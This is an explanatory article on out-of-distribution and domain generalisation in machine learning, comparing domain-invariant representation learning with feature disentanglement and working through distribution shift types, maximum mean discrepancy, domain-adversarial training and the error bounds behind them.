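# Domain-invariant learning and feature disentanglement as the two main approaches to out-of-distribution generalisation

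## What is out-of-distribution generalisation, and why does it depend on the representation?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict well on data drawn from a different probability distribution than its training data. The usual guarantees of classical learning theory don't cover this case, because they assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. That assumption often fails in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, cite driving systems that struggle when the light or weather changes and medical systems that fail outside the hospital that supplied their data. Much of the early work used small image classifiers, but the problem persists in newer models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats out-of-distribution generalisation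 as an aim for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products.

### Cows on beaches, dogs in sketches

The usual illustration is a classifier that tells cows from camels. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a photo collection in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A neural network can reach a low error on these photos by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", without using the animals' shapes. It then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach.

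Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but not cow. They also tested a network on images from camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists use to monitor wildlife. After training on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, the network misclassified 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from other locations in the same region. The network is old, so the absolute figures are dated. When they cropped each image to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than twice as high. Some background remains in the crops, but it probably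 doesn't explain the whole gap, since lighting and camera type also differ between locations.

In other cases the entire look of the image changes. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, a set of 9,991 images in four styles: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Every style contains the same seven categories, including dog, giraffe and guitar. Researchers train a network on three styles and test it on the fourth. A pencil sketch of a giraffe shows only an outline, without coat colour or savannah, so a network that relied on colour and texture in the other three styles has few cues left for recognising the giraffe.

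### Domains, risk and the goal

A domain, or environment, is a source of data with its own joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of every combination of an input X and a label Y. The photos in PACS form one domain and the sketches another. For a model h, the risk in domain e is its average loss there:

Rᵉ(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from Pᵉ(X, Y).

The loss ℓ scores a single prediction, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. We have only n examples from the distribution, so ordinary training minimises the average loss on those examples, (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ). This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). When the data come from several domains, ERM pools them and ignores which domain each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues think this wastes information. For example, the makers of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, shuffled the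 writers between its training and test parts. This made the two parts alike, but it also destroyed the evidence of which features of a digit stay the same from writer to writer.

In domain generalisation the algorithm receives labelled data from M source domains, all with different joint distributions, and nothing from the domain on which it will have to perform. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, an influential survey of the field, write the goal as

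minₕ E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P^test(X, Y),

where P^test differs from every source distribution. The formula states an aim and not a procedure, since nobody can compute the quantity in it during training. Arjovsky and colleagues set a stricter, worst-case goal:

minₕ max Rᵉ(h), with the maximum over all domains e in a set E_all.

E_all contains the source domains and every possible related domain, including hypothetical ones such as a domain in which the Sun has been switched off. The two formulas can favour different models. A classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows does well under the first formula if the unseen domain is another country with cows in pastures. Under the second, a single possible domain with cows on beaches is enough to rule it out.

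Domain adaptation is easier than domain generalisation because the algorithm also receives unlabelled data from the target domain. In the PACS example, it would receive sketches without their category names, and could compare them with the photos and adjust to the difference. In domain generalisation, the algorithm receives no target data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization* (2026) still defines the task this way, with labelled source data and no access to the target.

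### How domains differ

The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y can be written as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), where P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input and P(X|Y) is the probability of each input given the label. In the common kinds of distribution shift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

**The inputs change.** Suppose that a disease affects 10% of patients over 65 and 2% of younger patients at each of two hospitals. Patients over 65 make up 20% of the patients at one hospital and 60% at the other. The overall disease rate is then 3.6% at the first and 6.8% at the second, but P(Y|X) is the same at both, so a model that has learned the correct 10% and 2% needs no changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of change, in which P(X) differs but P(Y|X) does not,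 as covariate shift. It is harmful where the new domain contains inputs that were rare or absent in training, because the training data did not determine P(Y|X) for those inputs.

**The label frequencies change.** In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia predictor trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and still used during a winter outbreak. Suppose the predictor's only input is whether a patient has a cough, and that 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients have one. A patient with a cough has about a 0.8% probability of pneumonia when prevalence is 0.1%, but about 30% when prevalence is 5%. The old predictions are therefore far too low during the outbreak, even though the disease produces the same symptoms as before and P(X|Y) is unchanged. This is called label shift. Lipton and colleagues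 correct for it by estimating the new label frequencies from unlabelled test data, which is not available in domain generalisation.

**The relation between input and label changes.** In the cow example of Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one domain stand on grass and 90% in another. If we also assume that cows and camels are equally common, and that 20% of the camels in the first domain and 10% in the second stand on grass, the rule "green means cow" is right for 80% of the pictures in the first domain and 90% in the second. In a third domain, where 10% of the cows and 90% of the camels stand on grass, the rule is right for only 10%. A feature like the green background, whose relation to the label holds in the training domains but can change or reverse elsewhere, is called a spurious feature. The relation can also change because people use the labels differently. In an example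 from Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so the same bottle needs a different label in another region. Many authors call this concept shift.

The cow example, however, fits two of these descriptions. A cow on a beach is still a cow, so the label is unchanged given the whole picture, and the shift is a covariate shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in most of the image benchmarks they compare, the domain changes the pictures but probably not the true mapping from picture to label. The relation between input and label changes only when the model reduces the picture to its background. The kind of shift a classifier faces therefore depends partly on the features it uses to predict.

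### What a change of representation can do

Many models have the form f(g(x)). The feature extractor g turns the input x into a representation, usually a list of numbers, and the classifier f turns the representation into a prediction. If g gives the same output for a cow on grass and the same cow on sand, f has to return the same prediction for both. Whatever g discards cannot affect the prediction in any domain, including those nobody has observed yet.

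Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example in which one can follow this exactly. There are two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a numerical label Y:

- X₁ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ².
- Y equals X₁ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ².
- X₂ equals Y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1.

So X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it. The source domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. In both, X₂ predicts Y much better than X₁ does, because it differs from Y only by a little noise. A least-squares fit within one domain gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two gives the predictor X₁/16 + 15X₂/16. Suppose an outside influence then fixes X₂ at one million, which E_all allows, while σ² stays at 10. The mean squared errors are as follows.

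| Predictor | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 | X₂ fixed at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, using X₁ and X₂ | 0.92 | 0.96 | about 880 billion |
| g keeps X₁ only, f has weight 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The representation that drops X₂ is the only safe one here, but its average training error is 15, against less than 1 for ERM, so minimising training error alone will never select it. The objective must also use the division into domains, since the pooled data contain no sign that X₂ is unreliable. Comparing the domains reveals this, because the best weight on X₁ by itself is 1 in both, whereas the weights in every fit that includes X₂ change with σ².

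When the inputs come as separate variables X₁ and X₂, a bad input can simply be deleted. In photographs, no fixed set of pixels is the background, because the same pixel can show a cow in one picture and grass in the next. The extractor g must first build features that represent the animal and the landscape separately, and only then can training discard one of them. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, already described a good representation as crucial for adapting a classifier to a new domain in 2006. A good representation does not solve every problem, however. In the pneumonia example, the cough is a good feature, and discarding it would not reveal that the disease has become fifty times as common.

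### Why every method needs an assumption

Choosing what to discard requires an assumption about what will stay fixed, and data from the source domains alone cannot provide it. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with a classifier of cats and dogs whose training images all have a red pixel in the top-left corner. One rule classifies images by the animal. Another does the same when the pixel is red but gives the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training images perfectly, and a network can represent them about equally easily, but they disagree on every image with a yellow pixel. More training images with a red pixel would not help choose between them. Aaronson and colleagues identify this as the riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green up to some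 future date and blue afterwards, so every green emerald seen so far is as much evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green.

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this example for a countably infinite set of inputs, two possible labels without noise, and any collection of at least three candidate rules. However large the number M, there is a choice of M training inputs from which no algorithm can recover the true rule in every case. With only two labels, at least two of any three rules must agree at each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If all M training inputs come from those inputs, the training data are identical whichever rule of the pair is true, so the algorithm returns the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one.

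The theorem requires exact recovery and allows an adversary to pick the training inputs, conditions that are harsher than those met in practice. But Yang and colleagues argue that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the obstacle, because a guarantee must still specify what connects the observed inputs to the unobserved ones.

Giving the algorithm unlabelled data from the target domain does not guarantee success either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, even when P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, neither similarity of the inputs nor the existence of one classifier that does well in both is enough on its own.

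Suitable assumptions make out-of-distribution generalisation more achievable. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that linear rules can be learned from sufficiently many training domains if the domains are restricted, for instance to Gaussian inputs within each class. Aaronson and colleagues instead assume that the true rule depends on only k of the n features, and search only among rules that also depend on k features. A rule that fits enough training data then keeps its low error on any test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by the true rule and the learned rule, even if all other features change arbitrarily. The match must include the learned rule's features because that rule might use the corner pixel. The amount of data needed grows only with k log n, plus a term for the complexity of the rules.

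Even this assumption depends on the choice of representation. Goodman replied to those who prefer "green" as the simpler hypothesis that "green" would be the complicated one in a language with "grue" as a basic word. Similarly, a rule that depends on one feature under one choice of g can depend on many under another, so "few features" has no definite meaning until we fix the features.

Domain generalisation usually assumes an invariance, a statistical property that the source domains share and that the unseen domain will share too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that algorithms differ in which invariance they assume and how they estimate it. Wang and colleagues divide the algorithms that work on the representation g into two families. One keeps only what is stable across the source domains, and the other splits the representation into a shared part and a domain-specific part.

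## Who divided the methods into two families, and on what grounds?

The division goes back to a six-page survey that Wang and colleagues presented in 2021 at IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, and later expanded into a much longer paper. Both versions sort the methods for unseen domains into three groups, according to what each method changes.

Data manipulation methods change the training examples. To help a classifier cope with sketches, for example, someone could convert some training photos into line drawings, or use a generative model to produce pictures in new styles, and then train on the old and new pictures together. Learning strategy methods change the training procedure. In meta-learning, for instance, the algorithm sets some source domains aside and updates the model on the others so that the error on the set-aside domains also falls. Representation learning methods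 change the feature extractor g, and Wang and colleagues call this the most popular of the three groups.

The two families subdivide only this last group. Wang and colleagues call them domain-invariant representation learning and feature disentanglement, and base the split on "different learning principles". They don't state the two principles in general terms. The difference is easiest to see in their formulas.

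### Two objectives

The first formula covers representation learning as a whole:

min E[ℓ(f(g(x)), y)] + λ ℓ_reg, with the minimum over f and g.

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, averaged over the source data. The second, called a regulariser, is a penalty on some unwanted property of the model, and the number λ sets its weight. When λ = 0, the formula is ERM. In the domain-invariant family, the penalty grows with some measured difference between the source domains after g has processed them. Suppose one feature records how colourful a picture is. It is high for the photos in PACS and close to zero for the sketches, so it adds to the penalty, and training tends to remove it unless the prediction loss would rise by more than the penalty falls. The prediction loss is still needed because an extractor that returned the same number for every picture would make all domains look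 identical, but no classifier could then tell a dog from a guitar.

For disentanglement there are two extractors and a third term:

min E[ℓ(f(g_c(x)), y)] + λ ℓ_reg + μ ℓ_recon([g_c(x), g_s(x)], x), with the minimum over g_c, g_s and f.

The extractor g_c produces the domain-shared features and g_s the domain-specific ones. The classifier f receives only g_c(x), so in this general form the domain-specific features play no part in the prediction. Here the regulariser keeps the two sets of features separate. The last term, with weight μ, measures how much of x is lost when a network reconstructs it from both sets. For a photo of a giraffe, g_c might keep the outline and g_s the colours and lighting, and together they would need to hold enough information to reconstruct the photo. Without this term, g_s could return a constant, which has no overlap with the domain-shared features, and the model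 would not have to represent the domain-specific features.

The first objective thus pushes the model to discard whatever differs between the domains, while the second pushes it to keep that information separate. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) give a practical reason for the second approach in *Domain Generalization*, another survey from the same year. Forcing all the features to be invariant is hard, so these methods let some stay domain-specific.

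The two families do not have equally strong theoretical grounds. Wang and colleagues trace the first to work on domain adaptation by Ben-David and colleagues, who bound the error in a target domain by the sum of the error in the source domain, a distance between the two input distributions, and the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both. Domain-invariant learning tries to reduce the distance by finding a representation in which the domains are more alike. In domain generalisation, however, nobody can measure the distance to the unseen domain, and Zhou and colleagues point out that aligning the source domains with each other may not be enough. Wang and colleagues cite no comparable founding theorem for disentanglement, although they report proofs that the data can determine the causal factor for some of its causal methods.

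### Seven kinds of method

Within each family, Wang and colleagues sort the methods by technique. The extended version has seven kinds, two more than the original. One addition is Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), a principle that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in their paper of that name.

| Family | Kind | What the methods do | In the 2021 version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-invariant | Kernel-based | They compare examples through a similarity function, the kernel, and look for a feature space in which the source domains lie close together. | Yes |
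| Domain-invariant | Domain-adversarial | They train a second network to guess the domain from the features, and train the extractor to make it fail. | Yes |
| Domain-invariant | Explicit alignment | They minimise a computed distance between the domains' feature distributions, or normalise the features to remove differences of style. | Yes |
| Domain-invariant | IRM | It looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every source domain. | No |
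| Disentanglement | Multi-component analysis | They train some parameters that all domains share and others for each domain separately. | Yes |
| Disentanglement | Generative modelling | They model how an input arises from separate factors, such as its domain, its category and everything else. | Yes |
| Disentanglement | Causality-inspired | They treat a change of domain as an intervention and look for the features that cause the label, such as an object's shape. | No |

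IRM is placed in the first family but doesn't fit its definition well. In 2021 Wang and colleagues defined the family's objective as minimising the gap between the distributions of the training domains, and the extended version of their paper describes it in nearly the same terms. But they also explain that IRM doesn't try to match the distributions of the features, and requires only that the best classifier on top of them be the same in every domain.

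Even the matching methods don't all match the same thing. An early kernel method, Domain-Invariant Component Analysis, matches the distribution of the features over all examples, while a later one matches their distribution within each class. "Domain-invariant" therefore has at least three meanings inside one family, and a feature can satisfy some of them but not others. If cows make up 20% of the animals in one domain and 60% in another, a feature that perfectly records the species has a different overall distribution in each domain, but its distribution within each class is the same, and so is the best classifier.

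A few methods also show how loose the sorting is. The 2021 version lists causal matching, a method by Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, among the kernel methods, but oddly says that it learned disentangled representations. The extended version lists it among the causality-inspired methods, which belong to the other family. Risk extrapolation, which penalises differences between the errors in the source domains, appears twice in the extended version, once next to IRM and once under learning strategy, among methods that train for the worst case.

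### How other surveys divide the field

Wang and colleagues wrote their survey at the same time as Zhou and colleagues, and each team presents its survey as the first on the subject. Zhou and colleagues divide the methods into eight parallel groups, including domain alignment, disentangled representations, data augmentation, meta-learning and ensemble learning, with no overall group for representation learning.

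They also state that most existing methods belong to domain alignment. Their overview lists 22 works there, against 20 under data augmentation, 12 under meta-learning and 6 under disentanglement. Their disentanglement group is narrower than that of Wang and colleagues, which also includes causality-inspired methods, but the gap is still large. If "main" refers to the number of methods, these figures support calling alignment a main approach, but not disentanglement. According to the same overview, all alignment and disentanglement methods require a label for the domain each training example came from, whereas many augmentation methods do not.

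Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, sort methods by their place in the learning pipeline: learning a representation without labels, learning a model with labels, and choosing what to optimise. Disentanglement belongs to the first stage. IRM and the methods that remove domain information belong to the second, as two branches of "invariant learning". This separates the families more than Wang and colleagues do, partly because disentanglement means something different here. Many of the disentanglement methods are variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They learn from a single environment and try to separate every factor of variation, for example an object's size from its colour. With only one environment, the data don't show which factors are domain-specific.

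*Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022), which shares its main title with the survey by Zhou and colleagues, offers a third scheme. It covers only methods that use causal theory and groups them by the stage at which they use it. Causal data augmentation applies the theory to the training data, and disentanglement applies it to the representation. IRM applies it to the classifier, because it looks for a relation between features and label that holds in every domain. All three category names begin with "Invariance via", so in this scheme invariance is the common goal and disentanglement is one way to reach it.

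### What the claim covers

The claim that these are the two main families covers only representation learning, and leaves out data manipulation and learning strategy. Wang and colleagues' category of representation learning also excludes some methods that they describe as learning generalised representations. They put self-supervised methods, which train a network on tasks such as reassembling a scrambled picture, and methods that manipulate gradients under learning strategy instead. They stress that the three groups are complementary, and cite one method that generates new images and then matches the features of the real and generated ones.

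Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the division, though not consistently. *SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026), a paper on decoding brain signals from new users, repeats it almost unchanged. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) labels seven of the methods it compares as domain-invariant and one as disentangling. Tamang and colleagues list feature disentanglement and IRM alongside contrastive learning, which pulls the features of related examples together.

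Other papers treat disentanglement as a form of invariant learning. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (2025) groups it with domain alignment as invariant learning, because disentangling methods also rely on invariant features to generalise. Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization*, list disentangled representations as one of several ways to obtain domain-invariant features.

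Some groupings omit disentanglement. *Bridging Domain Generalization to Multimodal Domain Generalization via Unified Representations* (2025) adopts Wang and colleagues' three groups but describes representation learning as domain-invariant learning alone. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization* has four families: alignment (including IRM), meta-learning, data augmentation and regularisation. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) organises the field around two ideas, alignment and diversification (widening the range of the training data). For graph data, *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* (2026) instead pairs disentanglement-based methods with causality-based methods, though Wang and colleagues would mostly put both in the same family.

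These differences matter little if the labels only organise a literature review, but they matter more if a reader takes "two main families" to mean that a method must belong to one or the other. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, avoid this problem by classifying methods according to the component they modify: the initial weights, the architecture or the training objective. They say explicitly that one model can combine all three, and they expect its success to depend on the whole combination. In their scheme, a penalty on differences between domains changes the objective and leaves the designer free to choose any starting weights and architecture.

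The survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which covers methods that label every pixel of an image, makes a different first division, between "classic" methods, which try to extract general features from the source data, and newer ones that start with a foundation model. Such a model has already learned broadly useful features from huge collections of web images, and the newer methods aim to preserve those features while adapting the model to the task. Both of Wang and colleagues' objectives are closer to the classic methods, because they use the source domains to decide which features count as shared.

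## How does matching feature distributions work, and when does it fail?

To penalise a difference between domains, a training algorithm must measure it. Gradient descent must be able to reduce this measure, and the algorithm must estimate it from samples because the true feature distributions are unknown. Two common choices are the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages, and the error of an extra classifier that predicts which domain each example came from.

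### Maximum mean discrepancy

A simple way to compare two samples is to pick a function, average it over each sample and subtract one average from the other. If the underlying distributions differ, some function has a different average under each. But we can't allow every function, because a sufficiently jagged one gives different averages on almost any two finite samples, including two from the same distribution. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) therefore allows only functions that are smooth in a certain sense, and defines the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the largest difference in averages that any of these functions gives.

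A kernel k(x, y), which scores how similar two points are, makes "smooth" precise. Every kernel corresponds to a feature map φ, which turns a point into a vector, possibly an infinitely long one, such that k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y). The allowed functions are the inner products of φ(x) with a fixed vector w whose norm is at most 1. The average of such a function under a distribution P is the inner product of w with μ_P, the average of φ(x) under P. The difference between the averages under P and Q is therefore largest when w points in the direction of μ_P − μ_Q, which gives

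MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

Squaring this and multiplying out leaves only values of the kernel, so nobody has to write down φ:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The squared MMD is the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between P and Q. To estimate it, we replace each expectation with an average over all pairs in the samples.

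Suppose a network gives the feature values 0 and 1 to two pictures from one domain, and 1 and 2 to two pictures from another. Take the Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), which is 1 for equal values, 0.607 for values 1 apart and 0.135 for values 2 apart.

- Within the first domain, the four pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) have an average similarity of (1 + 0.607 + 0.607 + 1)/4 = 0.803.
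- Within the second domain, the distances are the same, so the average is again 0.803.
- Between the domains, the pairs (0,1), (0,2), (1,1) and (1,2) have an average similarity of (0.607 + 0.135 + 1 + 0.607)/4 = 0.587.

The squared MMD is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587, or about 0.43. This estimate pairs each point with itself, which biases it upwards. Gretton and colleagues also give an unbiased version that leaves out those pairs, and here it is 0.04. The gap is large because each sample has only two points, and it shrinks as the samples grow.

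### How the choice of measure matters

Now suppose the feature values are −1 and 1 in one domain and −2 and 2 in the other. With the linear kernel k(x, y) = xy, the feature map is the number itself, so the MMD is the difference between the means. Both means are 0, so the penalty is 0 and does not push the feature to change during training, even though its size distinguishes the domains. The Gaussian kernel gives 0.568 + 0.500 − 2 × 0.309, or about 0.45.

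Another option is to compare covariances, which record how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. *Scatter Component Analysis* (Ghifary, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2015) describes correlation alignment (CORAL) as aligning the covariance matrices of the source and the target. With a single feature, that means matching the variance. The table compares the three measures on the two earlier examples and on a third, in which the source and target have the same mean and variance.

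| Feature in domain 1 | Feature in domain 2 | Squared MMD, linear kernel | Variances | Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally often | 1 or 2, equally often | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.43 |
| −1 or 1, equally often | −2 or 2, equally often | 0 | 1 and 4 | 0.45 |
| −1 or 1, equally often | 0 three-quarters of the time, otherwise −2 or 2 equally often | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.15 |

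Covariance matching misses the difference in the first row, and the linear kernel misses the differences in the other two. A polynomial kernel of degree two would detect the first two differences but not the third, because it cannot separate distributions with the same mean and variance. Gretton and colleagues show that with a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

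Despite that guarantee, the Gaussian kernel gives a weak training signal when the domains' features are far apart. If one domain's feature is always 0 and the other's is always 5, the squared MMD is 2.00 to two decimals, and it is still 2.00 if the other's is always 50. The gradient is therefore close to zero until the domains are already near each other. A wider kernel avoids this but is less sensitive to small differences.

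Early kernel methods apply these measures without a deep network, to a projection of φ(x) onto a few dimensions. Ghifary and colleagues' method uses "scatter", the mean squared distance of points from their centre. Its projection increases the overall scatter of the data and the separation between classes. It also reduces the scatter within each class and the scatter of the domains' average feature maps around a common centre. For two equally weighted domains, this last scatter is a quarter of the squared MMD. Finding the best projection reduces to an eigenvalue problem, so the solution is exact and fast to compute.

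In a deep network, the MMD instead becomes the regulariser in the general domain-invariant objective. With several source domains, the penalty can average the MMD over all pairs. Chen, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalization with Small Data*, do this for breast tissue images that differ in staining colour and tissue density across three institutes. Because they have few images, they represent each one as a distribution of possible feature vectors and extend the MMD to compare collections of these distributions.

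### Domain-adversarial training

A classifier trained to guess the domain from the features can also measure how much two domains differ. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, use a distance that Ben-David and colleagues proposed, 2(1 − 2e), where e is the classifier's error rate. The distance is 0 if the classifier is wrong half the time, which means it can't distinguish the two domains' features better than chance. It is 1.6 if the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, and 2 if it is never wrong.

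Their method trains three networks together: a feature extractor g, a label predictor f and a domain classifier D. It was designed for domain adaptation, so the target images have no labels. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The extractor g computes features for a batch of labelled source images and unlabelled target images.
2. The label predictor f predicts the category of each source image from its features, which gives a label loss L_y.
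3. The domain classifier D predicts the domain of every image from its features, which gives a domain loss L_d.
4. The parameters θ of each network take a small step, with step size η:

θ_f ← θ_f − η ∂L_y/∂θ_f

θ_D ← θ_D − ηλ ∂L_d/∂θ_D

θ_g ← θ_g − η(∂L_y/∂θ_g − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_g)

Training adjusts f to lower the label loss, D to lower the domain loss, and g to lower the label loss while raising the domain loss. The weight λ sets how much the domain loss counts.

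For example, suppose that slightly increasing a colour feature would raise the label loss at a rate of 0.2 and lower the domain loss at a rate of 0.5, because colour helps identify the domain. With λ = 1, the combined rate for g is 0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7, so g moves the feature down. If g instead minimised the sum of the two losses, the rate would be 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and training would raise the feature, making the domains easier to tell apart.

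Standard software minimises one loss for the whole network, so Ganin and colleagues insert a "gradient reversal layer" between g and D. This layer leaves features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies gradients by −1 on the backward pass. Ordinary gradient descent on the sum of the losses then produces the three updates above. In domain generalisation, D can instead distinguish between the source domains, all of which have category labels.

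The first test of the method used points that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The target points formed similar crescents rotated by 35 degrees and had no labels. An ordinary network classified the source points accurately but got some target points wrong, whereas the adversarial network got all the target points right. This case favours the method because the classes are equally common in both domains and a modest rotation brings each crescent onto its counterpart.

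D can also have an error of 50% because it is too weak to detect remaining differences between the domains' features. The theory therefore requires D to come from a set of classifiers at least as rich as the one that contains f.

### The bounds behind the methods

Similar features don't obviously lead to correct predictions. The usual argument that they help is the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) restate in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. It concerns two labels and a set H of candidate classifiers. Let R_S(h) and R_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h in the source and the target. The bound also uses two other quantities:

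- The divergence d. Take two classifiers in H and find how often they disagree in the source and how often in the target. The divergence is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs in H.
- The best joint error J. This is the lowest value of R_S(h) + R_T(h) that any classifier in H achieves.

Then, for every h in H,

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d + J.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier with the best joint error.

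1. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong there too or the two disagree. So R_T(h) is at most R_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source plus d.
3. Where h and h* disagree in the source, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate of at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

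Adding these up gives R_S(h) + d + R_S(h*) + R_T(h*), where the last two terms sum to J. For instance, if the source error is 5%, the divergence is 10% and the best joint error is 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

Ganin and colleagues derive their method from this result. The label loss reduces R_S, and the adversarial penalty reduces an approximation of d. The method has no term that reduces J, which nobody can measure without target labels.

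This bound compares a single source with a target that can be observed during training. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (Albuquerque et al., 2019) extends it to several sources and an unseen domain, using mixtures of the sources. A mixture of photos and cartoons might contain 30% photos and 70% cartoons, not pictures halfway between the two styles. If the divergence between every pair of sources is at most ε, the same limit holds for any two of their mixtures, because the gap between two mixtures is a weighted average of the gaps between individual sources.

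Let γ be the divergence between the unseen domain and the nearest mixture of the sources. We don't know which mixture that is, but it is at most ε away from the one we train on. If the same labelling rule in H is correct in every domain, the error in the unseen domain is at most the error on the training mixture plus ε + γ. Matching the source domains' feature distributions lowers ε, which is the theoretical case for using matching in domain generalisation.

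This argument assumes that γ is small and that the shared labelling rule holds for the features as well as the original pictures, neither of which can be checked during training. No collection of photos, paintings and cartoons looks much like a collection of sketches, so γ is small only if g happens to give sketches features similar to those of the other pictures. Researchers still build on the mixture argument, for example in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026). But Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, write that methods that match representations or gradients generally lack guarantees or rest on strong assumptions.

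### Perfect alignment with the wrong labels

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show what can go wrong with the third term, J. In their example the input is a single number:

- In the source, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is positive if x > −1/2.
- In the target, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is positive if x < 3/2.

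The rule "positive if x lies between −1/2 and 3/2" is right everywhere in both domains, so J = 0. If the extractor g adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, the features are uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, and any measure of the difference between the two distributions is zero. But the positives lie above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target. Any prediction for a given feature value is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a classifier's two error rates add up to 1. A classifier with no errors in the source is wrong on the whole target.

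The bound still holds, since J has risen from 0 to 1, but it is no longer useful. Zhao and colleagues derive an alternative bound that replaces J with the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. On these features, that difference is 1, its maximum.

A different extractor can align the features and avoid this failure. Suppose g still adds 1 to the source inputs but replaces each target input x with 2 − x. The features are again uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, but the positives now lie above 1/2 in both, so the same rule classifies both domains correctly. Both extractors have a source error of 0 and a divergence of 0, so the training objective, which doesn't use target labels, has the same value for the one that works and the one that fails completely.

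The extractor in this example treats the two domains differently, but Johansson and colleagues found the same problem with an extractor that only selects one input variable. Their inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label is positive if x₂ > 0. The source covers the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the square, and the target covers the other two. The extractor may keep either x₁ or x₂.

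| Feature kept | Its distribution in both domains | Best rule in the source | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | uniform between −1 and 1 | positive if x₂ > 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | uniform between −1 and 1 | positive if x₁ < 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the source, every point on the left is in the upper half, so "left" predicts a positive label perfectly. In the target, every point on the left is in the lower half, so the same rule is always wrong. Both choices again have zero source error and perfect alignment.

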